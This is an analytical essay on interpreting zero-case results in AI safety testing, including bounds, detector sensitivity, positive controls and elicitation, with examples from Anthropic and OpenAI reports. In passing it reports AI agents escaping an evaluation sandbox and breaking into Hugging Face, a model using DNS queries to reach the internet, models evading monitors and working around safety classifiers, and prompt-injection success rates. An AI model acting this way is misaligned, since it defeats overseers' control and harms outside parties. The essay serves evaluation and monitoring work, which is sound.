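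The design effect is an approximation based on variances, so putting an effective sample size into the rule of three gives only a rough answer. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound on the nominal count together with one from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. In this model, each cluster has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b) and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that a cluster of m trials comes back clean is

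[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

With ρ held fixed, the upper bound is the average rate at which the probability of finding no cases in one cluster, raised to the power of the number of clusters, equals 0.05.

### The browser test with 110 scenarios

In Anthropic's browser test, which made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on. Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack, and a program in each environment checks whether the attack worked. Every trial therefore gives the behaviour a chance to occur, and it is reasonable to assume a perfect detector.

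If the 1,100 attempts are independent, the upper bound is 3/1,100, or about 0.27% per attempt. If each of the 110 scenarios counts as one trial, the bound is 3/110, so an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once in at most about 2.7% of scenarios. That is also the bound per attempt in the worst case, where all ten attempts in a scenario succeed or fail together.

The results without safeguards help choose between them. If the 29 successful attempts had been independent, they would have fallen in about 26 scenarios, but they fell in ten. A beta-binomial model that matches both the success rate and the number of affected scenarios has a correlation of about 0.4. At that correlation, the bound for the clean result is about 0.8% per attempt. The design-effect method gives about 1.2%, which shows how rough it can be when there are no cases.

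The 0.8% bound assumes that attempts are as correlated with the safeguards on as they were without them. They may be more correlated, because if the safeguards stop every kind of attack except one that works reliably, the remaining successes would all fall in a few scenarios. The 2.7% bound doesn't need this assumption, so it is the better figure to quote unless Anthropic can measure the correlation with safeguards on. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also had no successful attacks with the same safeguards, but they faced the same 110 scenarios, so pooling the three results would not produce 330 independent scenarios.

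A coding test in the same card has an even wider gap between the two counts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, trained an automated attacker and let it make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's safeguards routed about 64% of requests to an older model, and every successful attack came through that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, none of which led to a successful attack. The upper bound is about 0.11% if those requests are independent and about 7% if each of the 40 scenarios counts as one trial. The requests are also not a random sample of the attacks, because the safeguards selected which ones Fable 5.1 answered.

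### Testing for absence and when to stop

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis is that the model's rate is at or above some safety threshold, and the evaluator needs enough evidence to reject it, which puts the burden of proof on the claim of absence. When no cases are found, the arithmetic is the same as before, and an evaluator needs 299 trials to reject a rate of 1% at the 5% level.

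They also calculate power, which here is the chance that an acceptable model passes. Power can be low even when there are enough trials for zero cases to support a rate below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold, gets through 299 trials without a case only 74% of the time. If the developer plans 473 trials and allows one case, the chance of wrongly passing a model at the threshold stays below 5%, and the good model passes 92% of the time. A plan that requires zero cases will often fail good models, which may tempt people to explain away the one case they find.

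Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims made for them. For example, 200 trials with no cases cannot support a claim that the rate is below 1%, because a model with a rate of 1% would still show no cases 13% of the time.

An evaluator can reduce the average number of trials needed by checking the evidence after each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio with each result and stops when the ratio reaches a limit fixed in advance. They report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

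Suppose an evaluator compares a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.1% and wants an error rate of about 5% in each direction. The model passes when the likelihood ratio falls to 1/19 and fails when it rises to 19. Each clean trial lowers the ratio by about 0.9%, so a model with no cases passes after 326 trials. Each case multiplies the ratio by ten, so the evaluator needs about 254 more clean trials to offset it. Testing a model with a true rate of 0.1% would take a little over 400 trials on average, compared with 628 for a fixed-length test with the same error limits.

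Checking the results early does not by itself invalidate a clean result. If the developer plans to stop at the first case or after 299 trials, a clean result still requires 299 trials in a row without a case. But starting again after a case makes a clean result more likely. A model with a 1% rate has a 5% chance of passing each new set of 299 trials, so a developer willing to run up to five sets has a 23% chance of getting a clean one. Reporting only that set, with its 1% bound, would be misleading.

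*Why Didn't It Check?* guards against this by fixing the schedule of requests, the scoring rules and a limit of one attempt before collecting data. Khurdi similarly required at least eight damage-producing combinations before counting the held-out models as confirming the miss rate. The study found only five, with an average miss rate of 57.5%, so Khurdi reported the result as underpowered.

Another stopping rule is to keep sampling until the estimate stabilizes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples and suggests that testers could stop then. If no failures occur, though, the estimate stays at 0% from the first sample. Fifty clean samples still leave an upper bound of 5.8%, and a prompt that fails 1% of the time would produce 50 clean samples about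 60% of the time. The rule is safe for null results only if testers continue until the upper bound, rather than the estimate, is small enough.

### Several behaviours at once

Safety reports usually cover many behaviours. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining the separate bounds for each can make the total too pessimistic. Suppose a developer searches the same 300 independent transcripts for ten behaviours and finds no cases of any of them. The upper bound on the rate of each behaviour is 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives an upper bound of 10% on the share of transcripts with at least one of the behaviours. But none of the 300 transcripts contained any of the ten, so the upper bound on that share is also 1%.

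Testing many behaviours separately creates the opposite problem, because each has its own chance of passing by luck. If ten behaviours each occur in 1% of trials and each gets its own 299 trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows no cases. One of the two corrections Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of behaviours. Each of the ten must then pass at the 0.5% level, which takes 528 trials with no cases instead of 299.

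The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the behaviours by p-value, which for a clean run is the chance that a model at the threshold would pass. It rejects the hypothesis that all ten rates are at or above the threshold if the smallest p-value is below 0.5%, or the second smallest is below 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. To say which rates are below the threshold, an evaluator needs a further procedure built on this test.

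Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. If a developer tests ten behaviours and will announce either that all ten rates are below 1% or nothing at all, it needs no correction, because if any rate is 1% or higher, the test for that behaviour has at most a 5% chance of finding no cases. A correction is needed if the developer instead announces whichever behaviours it did not find. Anthropic's sentence about sandbagging and strategic deception follows a list of behaviours that its monitoring did find, so a reader who wanted to put bounds on the behaviours it did not find would have to know how many the monitors were looking for.

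## Measuring what the detection method misses

The upper bound of 3/n assumes a detector that flags every real case. With a detector of sensitivity s, a trial ends in a flag only if the behaviour occurs (probability p) and the detector catches it (probability s). The chance of n trials without a flag is therefore (1 − sp)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

If a search of 10,000 transcripts raises no flags, the upper bound on the rate of cases is 0.03% with a perfect detector, 0.06% with one that catches half of the real cases, and 0.3% with one that catches a tenth. The detection limit rises by the same factor, so missing half of the cases weakens the search as much as discarding half of the transcripts would.

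The search bounds only the product of the detector's sensitivity, s, and the behaviour's rate, p. If the developer does not know s, a clean result could mean that the behaviour is rare or that the detector misses most cases. A detector that catches one case in 5,000 would raise no flags in 10,000 transcripts 14% of the time, even if every transcript contained the behaviour. If s could be that low, the result is compatible with any rate up to 100%.

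The number of transcripts, n, does not matter for the narrower claim that no case occurred in the transcripts searched. If they contain d cases and a detector with sensitivity s misses each one independently, it misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^d. At a sensitivity of 50%, it would miss all the cases 6% of the time if there were four and 3% of the time if there were five, so a search that finds nothing cannot rule out four cases at 95% confidence. At a sensitivity of 10%, it cannot rule out 28.

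Sensitivity is also an average over different kinds of case. Suppose 90% of cases are blatant and 10% are subtle, and the detector catches 95% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Its average sensitivity is 86.5%, which gives a bound of 0.035% for 10,000 transcripts. But the 90/10 split is a guess about cases nobody has seen. If all the cases are subtle, the bound is 0.3%, and a developer who cannot defend the split should use that figure.

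An automated judge (a language model that scores another model's output) can pass a harmful response as safe merely because a warning accompanies it, according to a paper Anthropic published in November 2026, as reported by the Indian newspaper Business Standard. If a judge always made this mistake and 30% of harmful responses carried a warning, its sensitivity could not exceed 70%. Finding no cases with that judge would also put no upper limit on how often the model gives harmful responses with a warning.

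Kaur argues that, when the testing budget is fixed, only raising the detector's sensitivity can make a clean result informative about a very rare behaviour. Regrouping or rescoring the flagged cases afterwards cannot recover evidence that the detector missed.

### Losses along a pipeline

Most large searches have several stages, and a real case enters the final count only if it gets through all of them. Suppose a filter keeps 70% of true cases, a model judge flags 80% of those, and a human reviewer upholds 90% of what the judge flagged. Together they catch 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%, of true cases. This doubles the upper bound from about 3/n to about 6/n, even though each stage keeps at least 70% of the true cases that reach it.

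Each percentage in that product refers to the cases that got through the stage before. A developer who tests the judge on a separate set of known cases will usually get a lower figure, because the filter mostly passes obvious cases, which the judge is also more likely to catch. Multiplying separately measured figures therefore tends to understate the share of cases the pipeline catches, which is safer than overstating it. When monitors run side by side and one flag is enough, assuming that their misses are independent tends to overstate the share caught. Two monitors that each catch 60% of cases would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they miss the same cases.

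Limited reviewing time can also cause a search to miss cases. If 200 flagged transcripts were waiting one week and Anthropic's researchers read their usual 50 or so, chosen at random, they would have about a 25% chance of reading any given flagged case. The sensitivity of the whole search would fall to about a quarter of what it would be if they read all 200. Reading the most suspicious transcripts first would catch more of the blatant cases and fewer of the subtle ones.

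Such losses also weaken the evidence from a red-team campaign. Kaur's campaign has success rates of 90% against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. If the evaluators rely on a pipeline that detects only half of the successes, they would see a success 45% of the time with the unsafe model and 5% of the time with the safe one. The likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is then 0.55/0.95, or 0.58. A reader's probability that the model is unsafe would fall from 50% to 37%, instead of to the 10% it would reach if the pipeline detected every success.

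OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a pipeline for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, screen the traffic first. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and people respond to the alerts. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag. Traffic from the company's most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of its coding agent, Codex, goes straight to the reviewing model.

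The random 5% sample hardly improves the catch rate. If the probes catch 70% of cases, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewing model to 71.5%. The sample is more useful for measuring what the probes miss, because each case found in it represents about 20 that they let through. If the later stages confirmed 40 cases in the flagged traffic and two in the sample, the probes would have missed about 40 cases, and their sensitivity would be about 50%.

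A sample that contains no cases is itself a null result. If the probes had missed 58 cases, a 5% sample would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. So if the probes had caught ten real cases and the sample contained none, their sensitivity could be as low as 10/68, or 15%. Even this figure assumes that the reviewing model recognises every case in the sample.

### The cost of avoiding false positives

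A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which it flags a transcript. Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 real cases. With a low threshold, the classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts, so staff must read more than 10,000 transcripts to confirm 95 cases. With a high threshold, it catches 50 and wrongly flags 0.01%, so staff read about 150 to confirm 50. The high threshold reduces the reading by nearly 99%, but it almost doubles the upper bound on the number of real cases when a search finds none.

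A high threshold makes sense for a developer who wants to show that something happened, because each flag is much more likely to be right. But it also misses more cases, which weakens a claim that nothing happened. Anthropic made this tradeoff when it limited its credential-misuse classifier to clear-cut cases, so finding no cases with that classifier is weaker evidence of absence than finding none with a more sensitive one.

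False alarms also show that the method was working. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts should raise about 100 flags in 10,000 transcripts even if the behaviour never occurs. If it raised none, either something went wrong in the search or the transcripts differ from those the developer used to measure the 1% rate. A reader can check this only if the developer reports how many flags its reviewers dismissed.

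Published scores often combine the two kinds of error. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, compares three OpenAI models as judges of conversations by their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, which is the machine-learning term for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

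Precision cannot exceed 1, so recall must be at least F1/(2 − F1). An F1 of 0.8 therefore means a recall of anywhere from 67% to 100%. A reader who knows only the F1 should use 67%, which gives a bound of 4.5/n. Sheahan's test set also contained a higher share of problematic behaviour than ordinary traffic does. Precision usually falls when real cases are rarer, so a developer should expect more false alarms per real case on ordinary traffic.

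### Positive controls

A developer can measure sensitivity directly with positive controls, which are cases known to contain the behaviour. It should mix them with ordinary traffic at the start of the pipeline and not tell reviewers which cases they are, because people who expect a planted case look harder. This measures the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, without the need to multiply the sensitivities of its stages.

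The number of planted cases is usually small, so the measured sensitivity is uncertain too. Suppose the pipeline catches 12 of 20 planted cases and finds no cases in 10,000 real transcripts. The observed 60% sensitivity gives an upper bound of 3/6,000, or one in 2,000, on the rate of cases. But a less sensitive pipeline could also have caught 12 of 20 by luck.

To allow for this, the developer can calculate a 97.5% bound on each part. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for 12 out of 20 is 36%. At that sensitivity, the pipeline would catch 12 or more only 2.5% of the time. The 97.5% upper bound on the flag rate is 3.7/10,000, or 0.037%. Dividing 0.037% by 0.36 gives an upper bound on the true rate of about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound has at most a 5% chance. With a perfect detector, the same result would have supported a bound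 of one in 3,300.

The table applies the same method to other sets of controls, always with no cases in 10,000 transcripts.

| Planted cases caught | Lower limit on sensitivity | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 12 of 20 | 36% | 1 in 980 |
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 60 of 100 | 50% | 1 in 1,350 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% | 1 in 1,540 |

If the pipeline catches all five of five planted cases, the upper bound on the rate of real cases is only slightly lower than if it catches 12 of 20. If it catches none, the lower limit on its detection rate is zero, and finding no real cases sets no upper bound on their rate.

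Adding controls can take less work than searching more transcripts. If a detector has caught 12 of 20 controls, testing it on 80 more and catching 60 of 100 overall tightens the bound as much as searching another 3,800 transcripts. Another 900 controls would tighten it much less, because by then the detector's actual miss rate affects the bound more than uncertainty about that rate. These figures assume that the controls are independent. Twenty edited versions of the same transcript might provide little more information than one control.

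### Are the planted cases too easy?

Positive controls may be easier to catch than real cases, because the people who write them often have the same idea of the behaviour as the people who built the detector. Anthropic's alignment audit missed a deliberately misaligned model in one exercise, but an estimate based only on the earlier exercises would have put its sensitivity at 100%.

Sensitivity can also change from one model to the next. In Gray Swan's coding test, Anthropic ran its models with and without a safeguard that inspects incoming content for injected instructions. Against a strong automated attacker, the safeguard cut the share of successful attempts on Claude Opus 5 by 80%, from 90.93% to 18.21%. On Claude Sonnet 5 without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering), it cut the share by only 7%, from 40.30% to 37.51%. These reductions are a rough measure of what the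 safeguard caught, but they differ too much to support assuming that a catch rate measured on one model holds for another.

Anthropic gives a further reason to repeat the measurement for each new model. In some of its tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than all the other models at evading monitors while carrying out a covert side task. It could also control the text of its reasoning, which monitors often read, more reliably than most predecessors. Anthropic treats both findings as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, controls made from an older model's transcripts would overestimate the detection method's sensitivity.

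One way to check the planted cases used as controls is to have a separate team write them, with instructions to get past the detector, and to report the detector's sensitivity at each level of difficulty. Another is to mix planted cases with real ones and ask people who have seen neither to pick out the planted ones. If they can, the detector may also be picking up on the features that gave the planted cases away.

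Running two detection methods on the same real traffic gives an estimate of sensitivity without planted cases. Suppose method A finds 20 cases, method B finds 15, and 10 cases appear in both sets. A found 10 of B's 15 cases, so its sensitivity is about 67% and the traffic contained about 30 cases. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. The calculation overestimates sensitivity if both methods tend to miss the same cases, as two judges built on related language models might.

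Real incidents discovered by other means are probably the most convincing controls. OpenAI used one to test its monitors. In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model escaped the controls of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in that evaluation, so the absence of alerts at the time was not evidence of anything. The company later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on. In this replay, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

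Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has appeared. It also covers only one incident, and catching one control out of one gives a 97.5% lower confidence limit of 2.5% on sensitivity. OpenAI expanded its monitoring considerably after the incident, so the people who improved the system already knew what this attack looked like.

The monitors also had many chances to detect the break-in. If they had only a 10% chance of flagging each suspicious transcript, and their misses were independent, they would catch an incident that produced 50 such transcripts 99.5% of the time. They would catch a single covert act in one session only 10% of the time. Sensitivity to long incidents with many agents therefore can't be used as an estimate of sensitivity to short ones.

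In September, a model in an OpenAI training run used DNS queries (requests that look up internet addresses) to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is good evidence that the system can react quickly, but it cannot be used to estimate the monitors' sensitivity, because if they had missed the escape, OpenAI might never have known about it.

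OpenAI also tests the monitors on simulated attacks, which Business Standard reports include attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable them. Simulations can supply enough cases to estimate a catch rate, and the evasion attempts make those cases harder. For Anthropic's monitors, the September card refers readers to section 2.23.1 of its August 2026 Risk Report, which describes the monitoring infrastructure. To put a bound on sandbagging, a reader needs the catch rate for sandbagging specifically. The monitors have caught Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers, but they may be much better at detecting that than deliberate underperformance.

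### Methods from animal health and epidemiology

Veterinary scientists face the same problem when they want to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. They can test only some of the animals, and the test sometimes gives the wrong answer. In 1998, Cameron and Baldock published a formula for the probability of any number of positive tests, given the size of the herd, the number of animals tested, the number infected, and the sensitivity and specificity of the test. Specificity, written c here, is the probability that a healthy animal tests negative. In a large herd, the probability that all n animals test negative is

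[p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × c]^n

When c is 1, this is the same as (1 − sp)^n.

The surveyor chooses a design prevalence, the lowest share of infected animals they want to be able to detect, and calculates how many animals to test. At a design prevalence of 5%, 95% confidence requires 59 negative animals with a perfect test, or 74 with a test that has 80% sensitivity. Because healthy animals sometimes test positive, Cameron and Baldock's method can also set in advance how many positives a herd can have and still count as free of infection. AI developers could set a similar limit for flags they cannot resolve, which would reduce the temptation to dismiss a doubtful case just to keep the count at zero.

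A contagious disease spreads, so once it enters a herd it usually infects more than one animal in a thousand. This gives the surveyor a reason to choose a design prevalence well above zero. But nothing similar keeps an AI model's behaviour above a minimum rate, so the developer has to choose the rate based on how much harm the behaviour would do. It can then claim only that the behaviour is rarer than that rate, which is weaker than claiming that the model is free of it.

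Epidemiologists more often want an estimate than a bound. Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to correct the share of positive tests, a, for the errors of the test. Positives come from infected people whom the test catches and from healthy people whom it wrongly flags:

a = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Researchers have recently applied this correction to language-model judges, estimating sensitivity (s) and specificity (c) from human-labelled outputs. If a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 3% of completions, the corrected rate is 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%.

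If there are no flags and no false positives, the correction formula gives a rate of zero whatever the sensitivity is. A "corrected rate of 0%" is therefore no more reassuring than the raw count, and sensitivity affects only the upper bound on the rate.

When a judge flags few outputs, its specificity matters most. Suppose a judge flagged none of 300 harmless test outputs, so its false-positive rate could be anything up to 1%. It then flags 0.5% of real completions. If its specificity is 100%, the corrected rate is about 0.6%. If its specificity is 99%, the correction formula gives a negative number, which people round up to zero. The developer cannot tell whether the behaviour occurs at all unless it labels thousands more harmless outputs or has people check the flags.

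The correction also requires the labelled outputs to resemble the ones under study. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. A developer that measured such a judge's sensitivity on transcripts attributed to other companies' models would overestimate the share of cases the judge catches in transcripts attributed to Claude.

### Elicitation as sensitivity

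A test for a dangerous capability can miss that capability, even with perfect scoring, if the testers never get the model to show it. The test's sensitivity therefore depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools or training.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original test had therefore found about 7% of the capability shown in the single-attempt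 result. They add that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it can be, so even the better result may fall short of what a model can do.

The Fable 5.1 card contains a similar comparison. Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario for each version. Against Sonnet 5 without extended thinking, the older attacker succeeded in 0.15% of attempts (12 of 8,000), spread over four scenarios. The stronger attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 40.3% of attempts and at least once in all 40 scenarios.

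An evaluator who had run the older attacker once in each scenario would have had a 94% chance of seeing no successful attack. With that result, the 95% upper bound would have been 7.2%, less than a fifth of the stronger attacker's success rate. The bound would have been correct for attacks like the older attacker's, but a reader might easily have taken it as a limit on all prompt injection.

Weak elicitation can also rank models or settings in the wrong order. Against the older attacker, Sonnet 5 looked slightly safer without extended thinking (a 0.15% attack success rate) than with it (0.3%). The stronger attacker succeeded about twice as often when extended thinking was off (40.3%) as when it was on (19.47%).

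Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test but a highly permissive one, because Gray Swan optimised it on the same scenarios that it then attacked. Real attackers usually don't know their target that well, and they run a growing risk of being noticed if they try 200 times. The 40.3% figure therefore doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in use. But the older attacker had the same advantages, so those advantages cannot explain the difference between the two results.

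For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart require evaluators to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities, which is achievable in principle. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. The developer must then prevent the model from being stolen, because a thief could train it in the same way. The requirement is stricter for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester drew out.

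Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed attempts to elicit a capability do not by themselves set an upper bound on it. But they can be strong evidence if the testers have shown that their procedure works on models that do have the capability. For example, they could apply it to models trained to hide a known capability and count how often they recover it. This is a positive control for elicitation, and as with other positive controls, real cases may be harder. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that extra training might bring out hidden abilities involving known types of software flaw, but nobody has training examples of undiscovered attacks.

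The procedure also has to fail on models that are acceptably safe. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% of the time against safe ones. Five independent failures of that procedure have a combined likelihood ratio of (0.10/0.15)^5, or 0.13. If the procedure instead succeeded against only 10% of safe models, a single failure would have a ratio of 0.11, which is slightly stronger evidence of safety than all five. The success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to interpret a null result, and evaluators should also try the procedure on models they already consider safe.

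Whether an evaluation counts scenarios or attempts affects which differences between models it can show. Without the extra safeguard, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5 without thinking, Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the scenario counts don't distinguish those models. The share of successful attempts does, ranging from 40.3% for Sonnet 5 to 90.93% for Opus 5 with thinking.

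Developers often test for a series of capabilities of increasing danger and report the highest level they found. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how far that level may fall short of the true one. They place danger on a single scale and let r(u) stand for how sensitive the tests are at level u. If the model's true level is y, the probability that the highest level detected is no more than x is

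exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from x to y

This is the probability that every test between x and y misses. If r is 0.5 per unit throughout and the true level is 10, there is a 37% chance that the tests will report 8 or less. r has to be about 3 per unit for the tests to have a 95% chance of showing that a model has crossed a threshold by the time it is one unit past it. This is the same 3 as in the rule of three, since both come from the logarithm of 0.05.

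If the tests stop at level 8, the reported level can never be higher, and the error grows by one unit for every unit the AI system improves beyond that. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing resources between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They acknowledge that it is usually hard to put accurate numbers into their mathematical model. The single scale is also a simplification, because an AI system may be far more dangerous in one field than in another. The mathematical model is probably more useful for deciding where to add tests than for assigning a probability to a particular null result.

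### Behaviours nobody named in advance

Sensitivity is defined only for a behaviour that somebody has described, and positive controls exist only for behaviours that somebody thought to plant. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators will overlook some risks altogether. For instance, a language model also trained on genomic data might identify a biological threat that people have missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and OpenAI supplements them with monitoring and adversarial audits. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, and that this is why it forwards the random 5% of unflagged traffic.

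Sheahan describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for problems without starting from a list of behaviours. The models read conversations from users whose settings allow this and looked for signs that the user's mood had got worse. They then checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar problems together.

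In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms. ChatGPT didn't check what the user meant before writing one that deleted whole rows, and the user lost data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. Sheahan notes that the macro problem would have been difficult to detect without the user's reaction.

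Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as other conversations to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. That makes them a good place to look for new problems, but searching only them can't support a claim that there are no violations. If the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and violations were twice as common there as in the rest, those conversations would contain only 18% of all violations. Even a perfect judge that searched only them would miss the other 82%.

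Sheahan tested whether the method could rediscover known differences between models. Without being told what to look for, the judges found differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that matched release notes and comments on social media, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is a kind of positive control for an open-ended search, but differences that users had already discussed in public are probably among the easiest to find.

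Sheahan also tested the judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 had a higher F1 score than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and o3 scored higher than o1, which was released about a year before the study. Sheahan attributes the higher scores to better recall and concludes that even fairly recent models were not capable enough for this work. A search done a year earlier may therefore have found no cases because the judge was weaker, and developers that keep old transcripts have good reason to search them again with a better one.

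A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, can estimate how likely the next failure found is to be of a new kind. The probability is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures found. If judges had sorted 200 failures into groups and ten of those groups contained only one conversation each, about 5% of further failures would be of a new kind. The estimate covers only failures that the search can detect. If ChatGPT deceived a user so well that the user went away satisfied, a search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse would miss it.

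## Reading figures such as "fewer than 0.01%"

Developers rarely publish both the number of trials and the catch rate, which a reader needs to calculate an upper bound. They more often publish a rarity figure, which states that a behaviour's rate is below some number. Anthropic's "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" is an example. A completion is a single response from the model, and one working session can contain hundreds. A rarity figure can be an observed rate that the developer rounded up, an upper bound on the true rate, or the detection limit of the search. These three numbers can differ by a factor of several even when they come from the same data.

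### One search, three numbers

Suppose a developer searches 200,000 completions and confirms 12 cases in which the model worked around a restriction. Assume for now that the completions are independent and that the monitors catch every case. The observed rate is 12/200,000, or 0.006%. The Clopper-Pearson 95% upper bound is 0.0097%. The detection limit, the lowest rate at which the search would probably have found at least one case, is 3/200,000, or 0.0015%.

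| Cases found in 200,000 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0015% | 0.0015% |
| 1 | 0.0005% | 0.0024% | 0.0015% |
| 12 | 0.006% | 0.0097% | 0.0015% |
| 15 | 0.0075% | 0.0116% | 0.0015% |

With 12 cases, the observed rate and the upper bound are both below 0.01%. With 15 cases, the observed rate is still below 0.01%, but the data no longer rule out a true rate above that. The developer could report "fewer than 0.01%" in either situation. If the monitors catch only half of all cases, the observed rate for 12 flagged cases is still 0.006%, but the upper bound on the true rate doubles to 0.019%.

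When the search finds nothing, the upper bound and the detection limit are the same number, because both solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The detection limit is the lowest rate at which the search would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, so it stays at 0.0015% however many cases the search finds. The upper bound is the highest rate still consistent with the result, so it rises with every case found. A developer's statement that its monitoring can detect behaviours as rare as 0.0015% therefore gives no information about how often its model shows them.

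### Detection limits in chemistry

Chemists have long reported results such as "less than 0.01 micrograms per litre", and they ran into the same ambiguity. Currie (1968), in *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, applied the definitions of "detection limit" then in use to a single radioactivity measurement and got values that spanned nearly three orders of magnitude. He proposed three separate limits:

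- The decision limit is the reading above which the analyst reports that the substance is there. A blank sample should exceed it only 5% of the time.
- The detection limit is the smallest true amount that has a 95% chance of giving a reading above the decision limit.
- The quantification limit is the smallest amount that the analyst can measure with a relative standard deviation of 10%.

For counted events with a known average of B false counts, Currie's formulas, in counts above B, are

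decision limit = 1.64 × √B

detection limit = 2.71 + 3.29 × √B

quantification limit = 50 × (1 + √(1 + B/25))

If people check every flag and discard the false ones, B is 0, and one confirmed case is enough to report that the behaviour occurs. Currie's approximate formula then gives a detection limit of 2.71 expected cases. The exact calculation gives 3, the same number as in the rule of three. The quantification limit is 100 cases, because a count of N has a standard deviation of about √N, which is 10% of N when N is 100.

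The invented search found 12 cases, a rate of 0.006%. This lies between 3 cases (0.0015%) and 100 cases (0.05%), so the developer knows that the behaviour occurs but has measured its rate only roughly. The two-sided 95% interval is about 6 to 21 cases, or 0.003% to 0.01%. To measure a rate of 0.006% with a standard deviation of 10% of that rate, the developer would have to search about 1.7 million completions.

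False alarms raise all three limits. If nobody checks the flags and the monitors wrongly flag 25 completions on average, the developer needs more than 33 flags before it can report that the behaviour occurs. The detection limit rises from 3 cases to about 19, or 0.0096% of completions. For such a search, "fewer than 0.01%" might just be the detection limit.

In *Fabricating Data* (2006), the environmental statistician Dennis Helsel argues against replacing each non-detect (a result below the detection limit) with zero, half the limit or the limit itself before averaging or plotting. The replacement value depends on the equipment rather than the sample, so it can create a trend or hide one. Helsel recommends recording each result as "below this limit" and using statistical methods that accept such values. Medical researchers use similar methods for patients who are still alive when a study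 ends, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long.

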